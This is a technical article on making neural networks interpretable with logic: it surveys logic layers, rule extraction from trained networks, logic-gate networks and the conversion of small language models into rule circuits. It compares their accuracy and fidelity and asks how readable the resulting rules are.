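The stamp doesn't appear in the formula, but it still reaches the unit at 8% strength. For a patient with fluid and no shadow, the sum is 2.29 − 2.27 = 0.02, so the output is "diseased". If the image also has the stamp, the sum falls to −0.02 and the output is "healthy". Although the formula has a fidelity of 99.5%, the stamp changed the output in this way for the five patients in the third row for whom the network and the formula disagree.

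Rounding can also make the formula and the network disagree. If the concept network gives the fluid a value of 0.95 instead of 1, the sum is about −0.09 and the output is "healthy", even without a stamp. The formula treats 0.95 as 1 and gives "diseased". A combination of concepts that never occurred in the examples has no row in the table, so the formula is usually false for it by default, whatever the network would output.

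Barbiero and colleagues call their method explainable by design because the architecture and the entropy penalty encourage simple formulas. That label is fair for the choice of concepts, but the formula comes from a table built after training, so its fidelity has to be measured.

### Results on four datasets

The experiments date from 2021, and the networks are small by current standards. Barbiero and colleagues used four datasets:

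- intensive care records of 32,536 patients, with 90 yes-or-no features, to predict who would recover;
- political data on 202 countries from 1789 to 2020, to tell electoral democracies from other regimes;
- handwritten digits, to classify each as odd or even;
- 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 108 attributes such as wing pattern as concepts.

They trained each model five times, holding out a different fifth of the data each time. Consistency measures how much the concepts in the formulas overlap across the five runs. All figures are percentages.

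| Data | Accuracy, entropy network | Accuracy, decision tree | Accuracy, ordinary network | Fidelity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 28.8 |
| Democracy | 94.5 | 85.6 | 94.5 | 90.9 | 46.3 |
| Odd or even | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Birds | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.1 | 99.9 | 35.5 |

The network with the logic layer was almost as accurate as an ordinary network. It was much more accurate than decision trees on the democracy and bird tasks, but the researchers limited the trees' height to keep their rules comparable in length, so taller trees might have done better. Even with that limit, the trees' rules had 30 to 67 terms, while the entropy network's had three or four, except on the digits.

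A fidelity of 79.1% on intensive care means that the formula gives a different output from the network for about one patient in five. The formulas for the two outcomes can also overlap or leave gaps. In one pair from this dataset, the first formula predicts recovery if the patient has no liver disease, stroke or cancer. The second predicts no recovery if the patient has cancer, or if the patient is old and received an abnormal amount of intravenous fluid on the first day. A young patient with liver disease but no cancer fits neither formula, while an old patient with none of the three diseases and an abnormal amount of fluid fits both. The network still predicts a single outcome for each of these patients, but the two formulas don't show how.

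The low consistency is a different problem from low fidelity. On the birds, the formulas matched their networks almost perfectly, but networks trained on different parts of the data used mostly different attributes. Many combinations of attributes can identify the same species, just as the rules "follow A" and "follow B" fitted the training data equally well in the earlier X-ray example. The formula can therefore be a good explanation of one network, but someone who reads it as a description of the species would learn something different from each training run. For a patient, the stated reason for a prediction would depend on which fifth of the data the engineers left out.

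### A correct rule that explains little

The odd/even task produced the most accurate formulas. The formula for "even" consists of five ANDs. The first is "zero and not one and not two", continuing through "not nine", and the others follow the same pattern for two, four, six and eight. According to Barbiero and colleagues, no other method they tested found the correct rule. A decision tree for the same task contained conditions such as a value for "nine" below 0.00002.

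The formula has 50 terms, although "zero or two or four or six or eight" would be enough for any image that shows one digit. The simplification step can't find the shorter version because the two formulas differ on impossible inputs. For an image that is both a zero and a one, for example, the long formula is false and the short one is true. This difference doesn't matter when each image shows only one digit, but the simplification step doesn't take that restriction into account.

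The formula also doesn't explain how the network recognises a digit. A separate image network with many layers turns the pixels into ten values, one per digit, and the logic starts only after that. Suppose someone writes a 4 that this network classifies as a 9. The output is "odd", and the formula attributes this to the presence of a nine. This is a faithful account of the last step, but the person wants to know why the network classified their 4 as a 9. The rule doesn't define what it means to be even, either. It is a list of digits, so it couldn't be applied to the number 12.

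The bird formulas have the same gap. One of them defines the yellow-headed blackbird as a bird with a yellow forehead whose primary colour is black, which is short and sensible, but it doesn't explain what in the photograph made the concept network report a yellow forehead. (Whether the network's "yellow forehead" really stands for a yellow forehead is a separate question.)

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes a model, H-CMR, that uses logical rules to predict concepts from other concepts, as well as classes from concepts. The model stores the possible rules in a memory, where people can inspect all of them in advance and check them against requirements. However, a neural network selects which rule to use for each input, and only the steps after this selection are logical. Someone could therefore see which rule the model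 applied without knowing why the network selected it.

### Reading the rule directly from the weights

A formula matches the network if it follows from the network's weights. *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) introduced a layer, TELL, that makes this possible by not allowing negative weights. Each output is a sigmoid of a weighted sum and counts as 1 when it exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the sum is above 0.

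AIhub's *TELL* (2025), a short article by Ragno, uses a unit with weights 5, 2 and 2 and bias −2.5. Its inputs are 0 or 1, so the output is 1 if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 2.5. The input x₁ is enough by itself because its weight is 5. Neither x₂ nor x₃ is enough alone, but together they give 4. The unit therefore computes

x₁ or (x₂ and x₃).

Turning on another input can never lower the sum, because no weight is negative. A program can therefore sort the weights from largest to smallest, add them up until the total is high enough, and skip all larger combinations that contain the one it has found. This search needs no examples, so the formula also covers combinations that never occurred in the data. If x₃ had a weight of −3, x₁ would not be enough when x₃ was on, and the search would also have to track which inputs are off. TELL expresses NOT by including each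 input twice, as x and as 1 − x.

This limits what one TELL layer can compute. With weights p and q on a and "not a", and weights r and s on b and "not b", the sum is pa + q(1 − a) + rb + s(1 − b) plus the bias. This simplifies to (p − q)a + (r − s)b plus a constant, which is an ordinary weighted sum, so by the 1969 proof about single units, one TELL layer can't compute XOR. Two layers can, and Ragno and colleagues combine the layers' formulas by substituting one into the other. But the first layer passes on sigmoid values between 0 and 1, while the proof that the formula matches the layer assumes inputs of exactly 0 or 1.

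The formula can also be far longer than the unit it describes. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs, each with weight 1, and a bias of −9.5. Its output is 1 when at least ten inputs are on, but the OR of ANDs has to list all 184,756 possible groups of ten. Ragno and colleagues acknowledge that extraction takes exponential time in the worst case. They reduce the problem by penalising large weights and removing the smallest ones partway through training. The network then continues training without the removed weights, so they don't affect its output the way the stamp did.

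Ragno and colleagues tested TELL on the four tasks that Barbiero and colleagues used and retrained the entropy network for comparison, running each model 15 times. They measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases satisfying the formula that the network also labels positive and the share of the network's positive outputs that satisfy the formula.

| Data | Accuracy, TELL | Accuracy, entropy network | Fidelity, TELL | Fidelity, entropy network |
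|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.3 | 78.9 | 96.2 | 71.5 |
| Democracy | 92.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 87.4 |
| Odd or even | 99.9 | 99.8 | over 99.9 | 41.0 |
| Birds | 92.4 | 92.6 | 98.0 | 97.6 |

The 41% for the digits is far below the 99.6% found in the original experiment. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because a formula that is never true would agree with the network on about half of the digits but have an F1 score of 0. The result also varied a lot between runs, which suggests that the extraction sometimes failed. The researchers who ran the comparison were proposing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune the entropy network carefully. Still, the comparison shows that a good fidelity score in one set-up doesn't guarantee a good score in another, so engineers who rely on extracted formulas should measure fidelity again each time they train a network.

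TELL's own fidelity is below 100% because of how it chooses between classes. Each output matches its formula perfectly, according to Ragno and colleagues, but several outputs can be on at once. If the formulas for two gull species are both true, the model picks the one with the higher score, and the formulas don't include the scores.

A test with an artificial rule shows how much a formula can leave out. Each example had five inputs between 0 and 1, and its class was 1 if x₁ was above 0.5 and either x₂ was above 0.2 or x₃ was above 0.7. TELL's best model learned this rule almost exactly, with thresholds of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. The best entropy network produced only "x₁ > 0.5". This formula correctly classifies 93% of examples, because the second part of the true rule holds for 86% of the examples with x₁ above 0.5.

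Other designs make the individual units logical. *LogicCBMs* (2025) adds a layer that learns which pairs of concepts to combine and which logical operation to apply to each pair. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which every unit computes an AND or an OR. A weight between −1 and 1 shows whether a unit uses a concept or its opposite, so the opposite doesn't need its own input. The network recovered the rules of noughts and crosses exactly from finished boards labelled by whether × had won. An earlier model, which had AND and OR units but ended in an ordinary weighted sum, combined many units to reach its answers, which made them much harder to read.

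### Extracting rules from a network that already exists

TELL and the entropy layer have to be part of a network during training, but many people want to explain networks that someone else has already trained without such a layer. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) builds rules from the hidden neurons of these networks.

For each neuron and each class, their method looks for the activation threshold t that best separates the class from everything else. It measures the separation with a quantity called purity:

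purity = (share of the class with activation of at least t) + (share of all other inputs with activation below t)

If a neuron is above its threshold for 90% of sad tweets and 5% of other tweets, it is below the threshold for 95% of the others, so its purity is 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85. A perfect neuron would score 2, and a useless one scores 1. The method keeps the neurons with the highest purity and treats each as a statement that is true when the neuron's activation reaches the threshold. It then writes each pattern of true and false values that occurs within the class as an AND, and joins these ANDs with OR.

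For example, suppose four neurons show the patterns 1111, 1110 and 1101 for inputs of one class. The OR of these three ANDs simplifies to p₁ and p₂ and (p₃ or p₄). Real neurons also reach their thresholds for some inputs of other classes, so the full formula describes the class but doesn't distinguish it well from the others. The method therefore trains a decision tree on the true and false values to get a shorter set of rules that separates the classes.

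The NeuroLogic paper compares its method with older extraction methods on four small datasets. On one about telescope signals, NeuroLogic used 6 rules with an average of 3.6 terms and reached a fidelity of 90.8%. CGXplain reached 91.5% with 7.4 rules, but they averaged 11.6 terms. ECLAIRE used 392 rules and had a lower fidelity. NeuroLogic did worse than CGXplain on a version of XOR with eight irrelevant inputs. It used 10.8 rules on average, where two would be enough, and had an accuracy of 89.6%, while CGXplain used 3.6 rules and had an accuracy of 96.7%.

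The larger test used DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters and six layers, trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules from the last layer classified 80.58% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the network itself. Rules from the first layer reached 38.92%. The last-layer rules consisted of 114 ANDs across the four emotions, with about four to six terms each, and hardly any used NOT.

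The rules and the network could be equally accurate but wrong about different tweets. Geng and colleagues report fidelity for the small datasets, but for the tweets they rely on accuracy. The rules also describe only the end of the computation, because the last layer comes just before the output. A rule that a tweet is sad because neurons 12, 40 and 311 are above their thresholds has the same weakness as a loan rule about V3 and V7.

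To connect the rules to words, the researchers therefore hide a word in a tweet and check whether the rule stops being true. If it does, they conclude that the rule depends on that word in that position. In the early layers, the strongest rule for sadness depended mostly on words such as "the", "i" and "of". In the last layers it depended on "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare". Hiding a word is an experiment on the network, so it gives better evidence than noticing that sad tweets often contain the word "sad".

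The rules that refer to neurons classify as well as the network, but they become much weaker classifiers when the neurons are translated into words people can read. The method's word list for sadness had an F1 score of 0.499, which is better than the 0.297 of an existing dictionary of emotional words but still poor. A tweet that is sad because of irony or context would probably contain none of the listed words.

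The same problem occurs with images. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes the features that feed into the last layer of an image network and adds up their contributions, starting with the largest, until the network's original choice has the highest total. This usually takes few features. Of the four networks tested, one had a median of one feature and another had a median of seven. To find out what a feature responds to, the method blurs part of the image and checks whether the feature falls below its threshold. In one network, the same feature was selected in at least 1% of the images for each of 534 classes, so a name that fits the feature in one class may not fit it in another.

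In a test of whether these explanations help people, 465 participants studied images with explanations and the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new images. VisionLogic helped them more than two established methods did on huskies and wolves and on otters and beavers. It also scored higher on two species of fox, but the difference was not statistically significant. As with the chess grandmasters, better predictions don't prove that people had learned what the network itself uses.

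The results of rule extraction still depend heavily on the method, as a comparison from August 2026 shows. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from networks that classify the points of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Its method first looks for features that are enough to determine the network's output for individual points, then turns them into general rules. On the Cora dataset, it reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while an earlier method, LogicXGNN, reached 78.6% with 318. On PubMed, the new method reached 99.9% with 31 rules, and LogicXGNN reached 69.7% with 153. On an artificial dataset, both had perfect fidelity, but the new method needed six rules and LogicXGNN needed four. The networks tested have no activation functions between their layers, so they are much simpler to imitate than DistilBERT.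 Even so, the 77 rules for Cora are a lot to read.

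## Can a whole network be made of logic and still be read?

Extracted rules cover only part of a network. The formula for a bird species starts from concept values that an ordinary image network supplies, and the rules for sad tweets describe a single layer of neurons. If every unit were a logic gate, logic would cover the whole network, because each step from the pixels to the class would be an AND, an OR or another operation on two bits. The circuit would be an exact description of how the network reaches its decisions, but it would explain them only if people could read it.

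Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* how to train networks of logic gates by gradient descent. Their aim was speed. Computer chips consist of logic gates, so these networks can run on them without multiplication. A single processor core could classify more than a million images of handwritten digits per second.

### How a unit learns its gate

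Each unit in these networks has two inputs. The wiring is set at random before training and never changes. The inputs have no weights, so the unit learns only which of the 16 possible truth tables to apply.

Gradient descent can't pick a truth table directly, because it needs slopes and there is nothing halfway between AND and OR. During training, Petersen and colleagues therefore replace each gate with a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1. Four of the sixteen are:

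AND: ab

OR: a + b − ab

XOR: a + b − 2ab

a and not b: a − ab

Each formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are independent and have probabilities a and b of being 1. For XOR, this is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which simplifies to a + b − 2ab. The formulas match the truth tables when the inputs are 0 or 1, but they can be wrong for values in between. If both inputs carry the same signal with the value 0.5, the XOR formula gives 0.5, although the XOR of a signal with itself is always 0.

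The unit also needs a gradual way to choose between gates. It has 16 adjustable numbers, one per gate, and a softmax turns them into shares. The unit's output during training is the average of all 16 gates, weighted by these shares:

output = p₁ × gate₁(a, b) + p₂ × gate₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆ × gate₁₆(a, b)

After training, discretisation keeps only the gate with the largest share in each unit. For example, a unit with shares of 0.40 for XOR, 0.35 for OR, 0.25 for AND and close to 0 for the rest becomes an XOR gate.

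| a | b | XOR | OR | AND | Output in training | Output after discretisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 1, once the inputs become 1 and 0 |

In the third row, the mixture's output is closer to 1, but the gate that is kept outputs 0. A circuit with many units that have not settled on one gate would behave differently after discretisation.

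Further training usually settles the choice of gate. The slope of the output with respect to one gate's number is that gate's share times the gate's output minus the mixture's output. In the third row, the slope is 0.40 × (0 − 0.60) = −0.24 for XOR, 0.14 for OR and 0.10 for AND. If the right output is 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 1, raises XOR's share from 0.40 to 0.51 and lowers the output from 0.60 to 0.49. Petersen and colleagues found that most units end up with nearly all of their share on one gate. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, discretisation changed the accuracy by less than 0.1%.

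### From gates to a class

The gates in the last layer are divided equally among the classes. Each class's score is the number of gates in its group that output 1, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. With 1,000 output gates and ten digits, each digit has 100 gates. An image of a 4 might turn on 71 gates in the group for four and 64 in the group for nine. During training the gate outputs are fractions, so the program adds them up within each group, divides the sums by a temperature, and applies a softmax.

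A network made entirely of gates therefore still ends with a count, and the count is a poor explanation by itself. To find out why the image got 71 votes for four, someone has to examine the gates that produced each vote. Every gate has two inputs, so in a network with six layers an output gate depends on at most 64 input bits through 63 gates, including itself. A person might be able to read one such formula, but *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier digit networks used between 800 and 6,400 output gates per digit. Comparing the votes for four and nine could therefore mean reading 12,800 formulas.

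The choice of gates makes the network harder to read. In a four-layer network for CIFAR-10, Petersen and colleagues found that XOR and its negation were the most common gates in the last layer. A reader can't tell how one input of an XOR affects the output without knowing the other input.

### Five gates, 72 gates, 61 million gates

The smallest trained circuit in this line of work draws a checkerboard. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) puts the same circuit in every cell of a 16-by-16 grid. Each cell stores eight bits and updates them using its own bits and those of its neighbours. The circuit had to turn random starting bits into the checkerboard in 20 rounds of updates. Of its thousands of possible gates, only 22 did more than pass on an input after training. Removing the gates with no connection to the output left five.

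Anyone who knows AND and OR can read five gates, but these gates describe one update of one cell, and the behaviour of the whole grid is less obvious. The pattern spreads from the bottom left to the top right, which Miotti and colleagues call an emergent property because they had built no direction into the model. The circuit also drew the pattern on a larger grid than it had trained on, and restored it after the researchers had switched some cells off and on again.

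They also trained a circuit on Conway's Game of Life, in which a live cell survives with two or three live neighbours and an empty cell comes to life with exactly three. The circuit got all 512 possible three-by-three neighbourhoods right, so it follows the rule exactly. But a correct circuit can be much harder to read than the rule it computes. This one uses 336 active gates for a rule that takes one sentence in English, because gates with two inputs have to build "exactly three" out of many smaller steps, just as AND, OR and NOT need a long formula for "an odd number".

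The table sets these circuits beside others that Petersen and colleagues trained in 2022 and 2024.

| Task | Active or total gates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 5 | draws the pattern |
| MONK-3, a small puzzle with six attributes | 72 | 97.7% |
| Game of Life | 336 | all 512 cases correct |
| Census records | 1,280 | 84.8% |
| Handwritten digits, 2022 | 384,000 | 98.47% |
| Handwritten digits, 2024 | 1.27 million | 99.35% |
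| CIFAR-10, 2022 | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 2024 | 61 million | 86.29% |

The small tabular circuits are the ones a person might study in an afternoon, but other readable models compete with them. On MONK-3, a decision tree was 100% accurate. On the census records, a logistic regression with 234 parameters matched the 1,280-gate circuit. Gates compare best on MONK-2, where a 72-gate circuit got 90.9% and the better of two decision trees got 70.4%, although an ordinary network with 162 parameters got 100%.

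The first version did badly on photographs, partly because random wiring seldom connects neighbouring pixels. Depth was also a problem. The 16 gates form eight pairs of opposites, such as AND and NOT-AND, and the outputs of each pair add up to 1. An equal mix of all 16 therefore outputs exactly 0.5 whatever its inputs are. Random starting mixes give outputs close to 0.5, so the signal fades after a few layers. The slopes that backpropagation carries from layer to layer also fade, shrinking to between a tenth and a fifth of their size at each gate. Even at a fifth, less than a ten-thousandth remains after six layers.

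*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems. Its networks slide small trees of gates across the image, so the same gates can detect a pattern at any position. Each unit starts with a share of about 90% for the gate that passes on its first input, which lets signals travel through many layers until training shifts the unit to a more useful gate. With this start, a network of 28.9 million gates reached 84.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.18% for the same design with random starting mixtures.

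Their five networks also needed many more gates to become more accurate. The smallest scored 60.38% with 400,000 gates, and the middle one scored 80.17% with 16 million. Going from 84.99% to 86.29% took an additional 32 million. At one second per gate, reading the largest circuit once would take almost two years without a break. The total counts a tree once for each position where it runs, so a reader would have fewer different trees to learn, but would still have to go through all the copies to follow one decision. If decisions are hard to follow because of a network's size, as Søgaard argues, replacing weights with gates doesn't solve the problem here.

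### Harder images and better teachers

Brändle and colleagues tried these networks on ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet with photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and up to 1,000 classes. They used three thresholds to turn each colour value into three bits, giving 9,216 inputs. A logic network with six layers of 256,000 gates performed nearly as well as an ordinary network with three layers of 512 units on up to 100 classes. With more classes, every logic network they tested performed worse than the ordinary one, and doubling the number of gates per layer made no significant difference.

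The number of classes wasn't the whole problem. On artificial patterns, the large logic network still beat the ordinary one with 2,000 classes. On 67 classes combined from several digit-like collections, the two were practically equal, at 83.4% and 83.5%. Brändle and colleagues suspect that each output gate uses too little of a photograph, since 64 bits are only 0.7% of the input. More layers would let it use more, but they would also weaken the slopes that training depends on. They would make the network harder to read too, since a seventh layer would double the number of inputs behind each vote to 128 and roughly double the length of its formula.

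Another way to improve a logic network is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a trained "teacher". For an image of a 4, the correct label says only "four", while a teacher might give 70% to four, 25% to nine and 5% to everything else. These percentages tell the student which mistakes are nearly right. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, train their students to minimise

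α × T² × (distance from the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − α) × (loss on the correct labels)

where T softens both sets of probabilities and α sets how much the teacher counts. Their logic networks learn the wiring as well as the gates, in alternating phases. On 20 tabular datasets, the gains from distillation varied and reached up to 15%, and some students did better than their teachers.

A distilled circuit doesn't explain its teacher, but people can use it instead of the teacher. This makes sense for a tabular task if the circuit is accurate enough and someone can read it.

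### What "interpretable" means for a circuit

Suh and Jha call logic networks interpretable by construction because they consist of real Boolean operators. This is true of each gate on its own, since a four-row truth table describes it completely, while a unit with a thousand weights has no comparable description. But the same reasoning applies to any number of gates, so by that standard the 61-million-gate circuit is as interpretable as the five-gate one.

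By that standard, ordinary networks would also qualify, since the chips that run them are made of logic gates. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the multiplication of two 8-bit numbers, an operation that a language model repeats constantly, as a set of formulas with 240 ANDs and 1,222 terms. The formulas gave the right product for all 64,516 pairs of numbers. Replacing a model's multiplications with these formulas would leave its outputs unchanged and its decisions just as hard to follow.

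A circuit is readable, in the useful sense, if a person can look at it and say why an input leads to its output. Testing this would take experiments like the ones with alien meals. Suh and Jha set out to measure accuracy, gate operations and model size instead, and Petersen and colleagues were interested in efficiency. So most of the evidence that people can read trained circuits comes from circuits small enough to print on a page.

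### Logic units inside a language model

Language models have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers let each token collect information from other tokens. Feed-forward layers then process each token separately, and they hold most of the parameters. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) replaces part of each feed-forward layer with explicitly logical units.

Each of these units computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, by applying a sigmoid to two weighted sums. It then passes on two products:

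"A and B" = A × B

"A and not B" = A × (1 − B)

With A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. The values stay continuous after training, with no discretisation step, so this is fuzzy logic. The weighted sums are ordinary sums over hundreds of numbers. A reader can see from the unit's form how A and B combine, but what they stand for is as unclear as it is for any other hidden unit.

Oskin trained a model with 125 million parameters in which a quarter of each feed-forward layer's budget went to logic units and the rest to ordinary ones. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of k means the model is as unsure as if it were guessing among k equally likely tokens. After two passes through the training text, the model had a perplexity of 18.36, against 18.32 for an ordinary model of the same size. It scored 79.0% on a grammar test, against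 82.3% for the ordinary model. Oskin's explanation is that a logic unit's two outputs always add up to A, so the unit provides one independent feature and one product, whereas the same parameters in an ordinary layer would provide two independent features.

Most of the logic units did little logic. If B stays near 0.5 for every token, both outputs are about half of A, and the unit acts like an ordinary one with a single input. Oskin found that B averaged about 0.5 in every layer after the first. Even in the first layer, B made almost no difference in 221 of the 257 active units. Fewer than ten units in the whole model combined two clearly distinct conditions in a way a person could name. One of them separates very common tokens, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo". The rest had operands that mixed many things, like the polysemantic neurons of ordinary models.

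Reversing B in that readable unit barely changed the model's predictions, because many other units carry the same information. Removing the whole direction that separates common tokens from content words did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The unit is good evidence that the model uses the distinction, but it doesn't cause any particular prediction.

The weak use of logic seems to come from the task. When Oskin trained the same kind of unit on parity, the share of units that used both operands jumped from under 1% to 48% just as the network learned to solve the problem. During language training, that share fell steadily in the first layer. A logical form lets a network use logic, but training it to predict the next token apparently favors other computations.

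### Detectors for "than" and "nor"

The clearest units in Oskin's work come from a further addition to the model. Grammar often depends on an earlier word, as when "rather" makes "than" likely, but the AND units look at only one token at a time. Oskin therefore added units that remember. Each computes a value M for the current token and keeps

E = the larger of M and γ × (E at the previous token)

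where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the memory fades. In words, E means "M was true recently". At the start of training γ was about 0.99, so the units forgot almost nothing. By the end, half of them had a half-life of about 1.5 tokens or less. With that half-life, a value of 0.95 at "rather" falls to about 0.60 one token later and 0.38 after two.

Four of these units were easy to describe. One has a high value after comparatives such as "more" and "rather" and makes "than" more likely. The others connect "made" or "caused" with "by", "turning" with "into", and "neither" with "nor". These descriptions are better than a list of inputs that activate a unit, because they cover the condition, the time span and the effect.

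The detectors are a small part of the model. Oskin estimates that people could name about 2% of all parameters, or 4% without the ordinary feed-forward units, and calls this a lower bound. The estimate comes from an automatic measure of how closely a unit relates to particular words, and no outside readers checked the names. The quality claim is also weaker for this version. The variant that did best on grammar scored 81.0%, below the ordinary model's 82.3%. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity was 96.3, worse than the ordinary model's 78.1. Oskin trained each version only once, so small differences between them mean little.

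Increasing the share of logic made training fail.

| Share of logic units | What happened in one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| 25% | training finished |
| 50% | training finished, perplexity 21.6 against 19.0 for the ordinary model |
| 75% | broke down at about step 136,000 |
| 90% | broke down at about step 24,000 |
| 95% | broke down at about step 32,000 |
| 100% | broke down at about step 16,000 |

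The breakdowns were sudden, and the 75% model had shown no sign of trouble until shortly before. Oskin suspects that the sigmoids caused them. Where a sigmoid's output is close to 0 or 1, its slope is close to 0, so little gradient passes back through it, and even less passes back through a product of two such values. Crisp logic needs values near 0 and 1, which is where this way of training works worst. Oskin's explanation is untested, but limiting the size of the layer's output only delayed the failure, so the cause is probably something other than large outputs.

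### Converting a trained language model into rules

Li and colleagues avoid the training problem by starting from a network that is already trained. They convert two small language models, including their attention layers, into circuits of rules, tables and counts. One is DistilGPT2, which has six blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The other is the first six blocks of BERT-base. Both had learned to classify short texts, and each is the teacher for its circuit.

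The circuit replaces the long lists of numbers inside the model with a few discrete symbols, and works like this:

1. A table gives each token one of 256 codes, which it keeps throughout, and one of 64 states, which can change from block to block. A special token that collects the result has 16 states of its own.
2. In each block, small tables score how relevant every other token is. The circuit selects all tokens whose score is close to the best one.
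3. The circuit records simple facts about the selection, such as "this attention head selected at least one token with code 31".
4. Rules turn these facts into the token's next state. Each rule is an OR of ANDs, and each AND has at most six terms.
5. After the last block, every fact that holds for the special token adds a whole number of votes to each class, and the class with the most votes wins.

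Li and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the last block. Each block then has to preserve only the distinctions that later blocks use, so it can merge states that make no difference later. They prove that the circuit's error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of its parts. If each of six blocks gave a wrong output for 2% of inputs and the final vote added no errors, the whole circuit would be wrong for at most 12%.

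They also tested a version in which learned rules, not scores, select the tokens. For comparison they used a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a weight for each class and ignores word order. All figures are percentages of correct answers for DistilGPT2.

| Task | Teacher | Circuit with scores | Circuit with rules only | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion of a tweet | 74.7 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
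| Sentiment of a film review | 88.3 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 76.3 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 80.1 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 76.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 68.1 |
| Is a sentence acceptable English? | 74.2 | 67.0 | 68.7 | 62.9 |

The circuit with scores is seven to eleven points less accurate than its teacher, but it beats the bag of words on four of the five tasks, mostly by a few points. The version with more rules is less accurate than the bag of words on four tasks. The results for BERT are similar. On tweets, its two circuits reach 71.1% and 61.8%, compared with 80.0% for the teacher and 63.8% for the bag of words.

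These scores are modest, but earlier methods for turning networks into rules often ran out of time or memory on larger tasks, and nobody had reported the accuracy of a whole language model converted in this way. The researchers estimate that a circuit on a special-purpose chip would process each text in one or two millionths of a second, 180 to 420 times faster than the original network on a graphics processor.

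### How much is there to read?

The rules themselves are a small part of the DistilGPT2 circuit.

| Part of the circuit | Terms, with scores | Terms, with rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Tables that assign codes | 117,382 | 117,211 |
| Selecting tokens | 109,283 | 757 |
| Rules for the next state | 1,436 | 6,123 |
| Total | 228,101 | 124,091 |

The more accurate circuit also has 2,262 facts with votes at the end, compared with 276 in the other, and both need a large table for the first step. Its 228,101 terms are far fewer than DistilGPT2's 82 million parameters, but reading them at one second each would still take 63 hours. The circuit that is easier to read does worse than a list of word weights on most tasks.

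Li and colleagues show how to read a decision with the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji. The circuit answers "sadness", 495 votes ahead of "joy". Of the 61 facts that hold, they list the three that favour sadness over joy the most:

- a selected token has the code shared by "exhausted", "feel", "feeling" and "alone", which adds 94 votes to the lead;
- a selected token has the code shared by "cry", "bad" and "lack", which adds 87;
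- a selected token is in a state that also covers "heart", "miss" and "lost", which adds 82.

The paper concludes that the decision follows from a short list of facts, but the three it lists account for only 263 votes of the 495-vote lead. The rest come from the other 58 facts and the classes' starting scores. "Exhausted" also counts twice, once through its code and once through its state. The attention head in question selected every token in the tweet, so it didn't single out any words. The explanation therefore shows only that "exhausted" and "cry" suggest sadness, which a bag of words could express just as well. The circuit's advantage should appear in sentences where one word changes the meaning of another, but the paper doesn't work through such an example or test whether readers could follow one.

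### What can the circuit say about its teacher's mistakes?

Li and colleagues fit the circuit only on training examples that the teacher classifies correctly. For DistilGPT2, this leaves 3,032 of 3,257 tweets. They reason that a small circuit can make only a limited number of distinctions and shouldn't use them to copy the teacher's errors. This is sensible if the circuit will replace the teacher. In their comparison, this filtering raised accuracy on tweets from 66.4% to 68.3%.

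It is a drawback if the circuit is supposed to explain the teacher, because people often want an explanation when a network has made a mistake. The published averages give a rough range for how often the circuit repeats the teacher's errors. The DistilGPT2 teacher is wrong on 25.3% of the test tweets. The circuit is right on 67.7% and gives the same answer as the teacher on 71.0%. If both are right on x% of tweets, they share a wrong answer on (71.0 − x)%, and only the circuit is right on (67.7 − x)%. The teacher is wrong in both of these cases, so together they can't exceed 25.3%, and x must be at least 56.7. It is also at most 67.7. The circuit therefore repeats the teacher's mistake on between 3.3% and 14.3% of tweets, or between 13% and 57% of the teacher's mistakes.

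For the other mistakes, the circuit gives a different answer, so its rules can't explain why the teacher made them. When the circuit does make the same mistake, its rules show exactly why, but the teacher may have reached it differently. The researchers correctly describe a reading of the circuit as exact for every decision the circuit makes, but as an account of DistilGPT2, the circuit has a fidelity of 71%.

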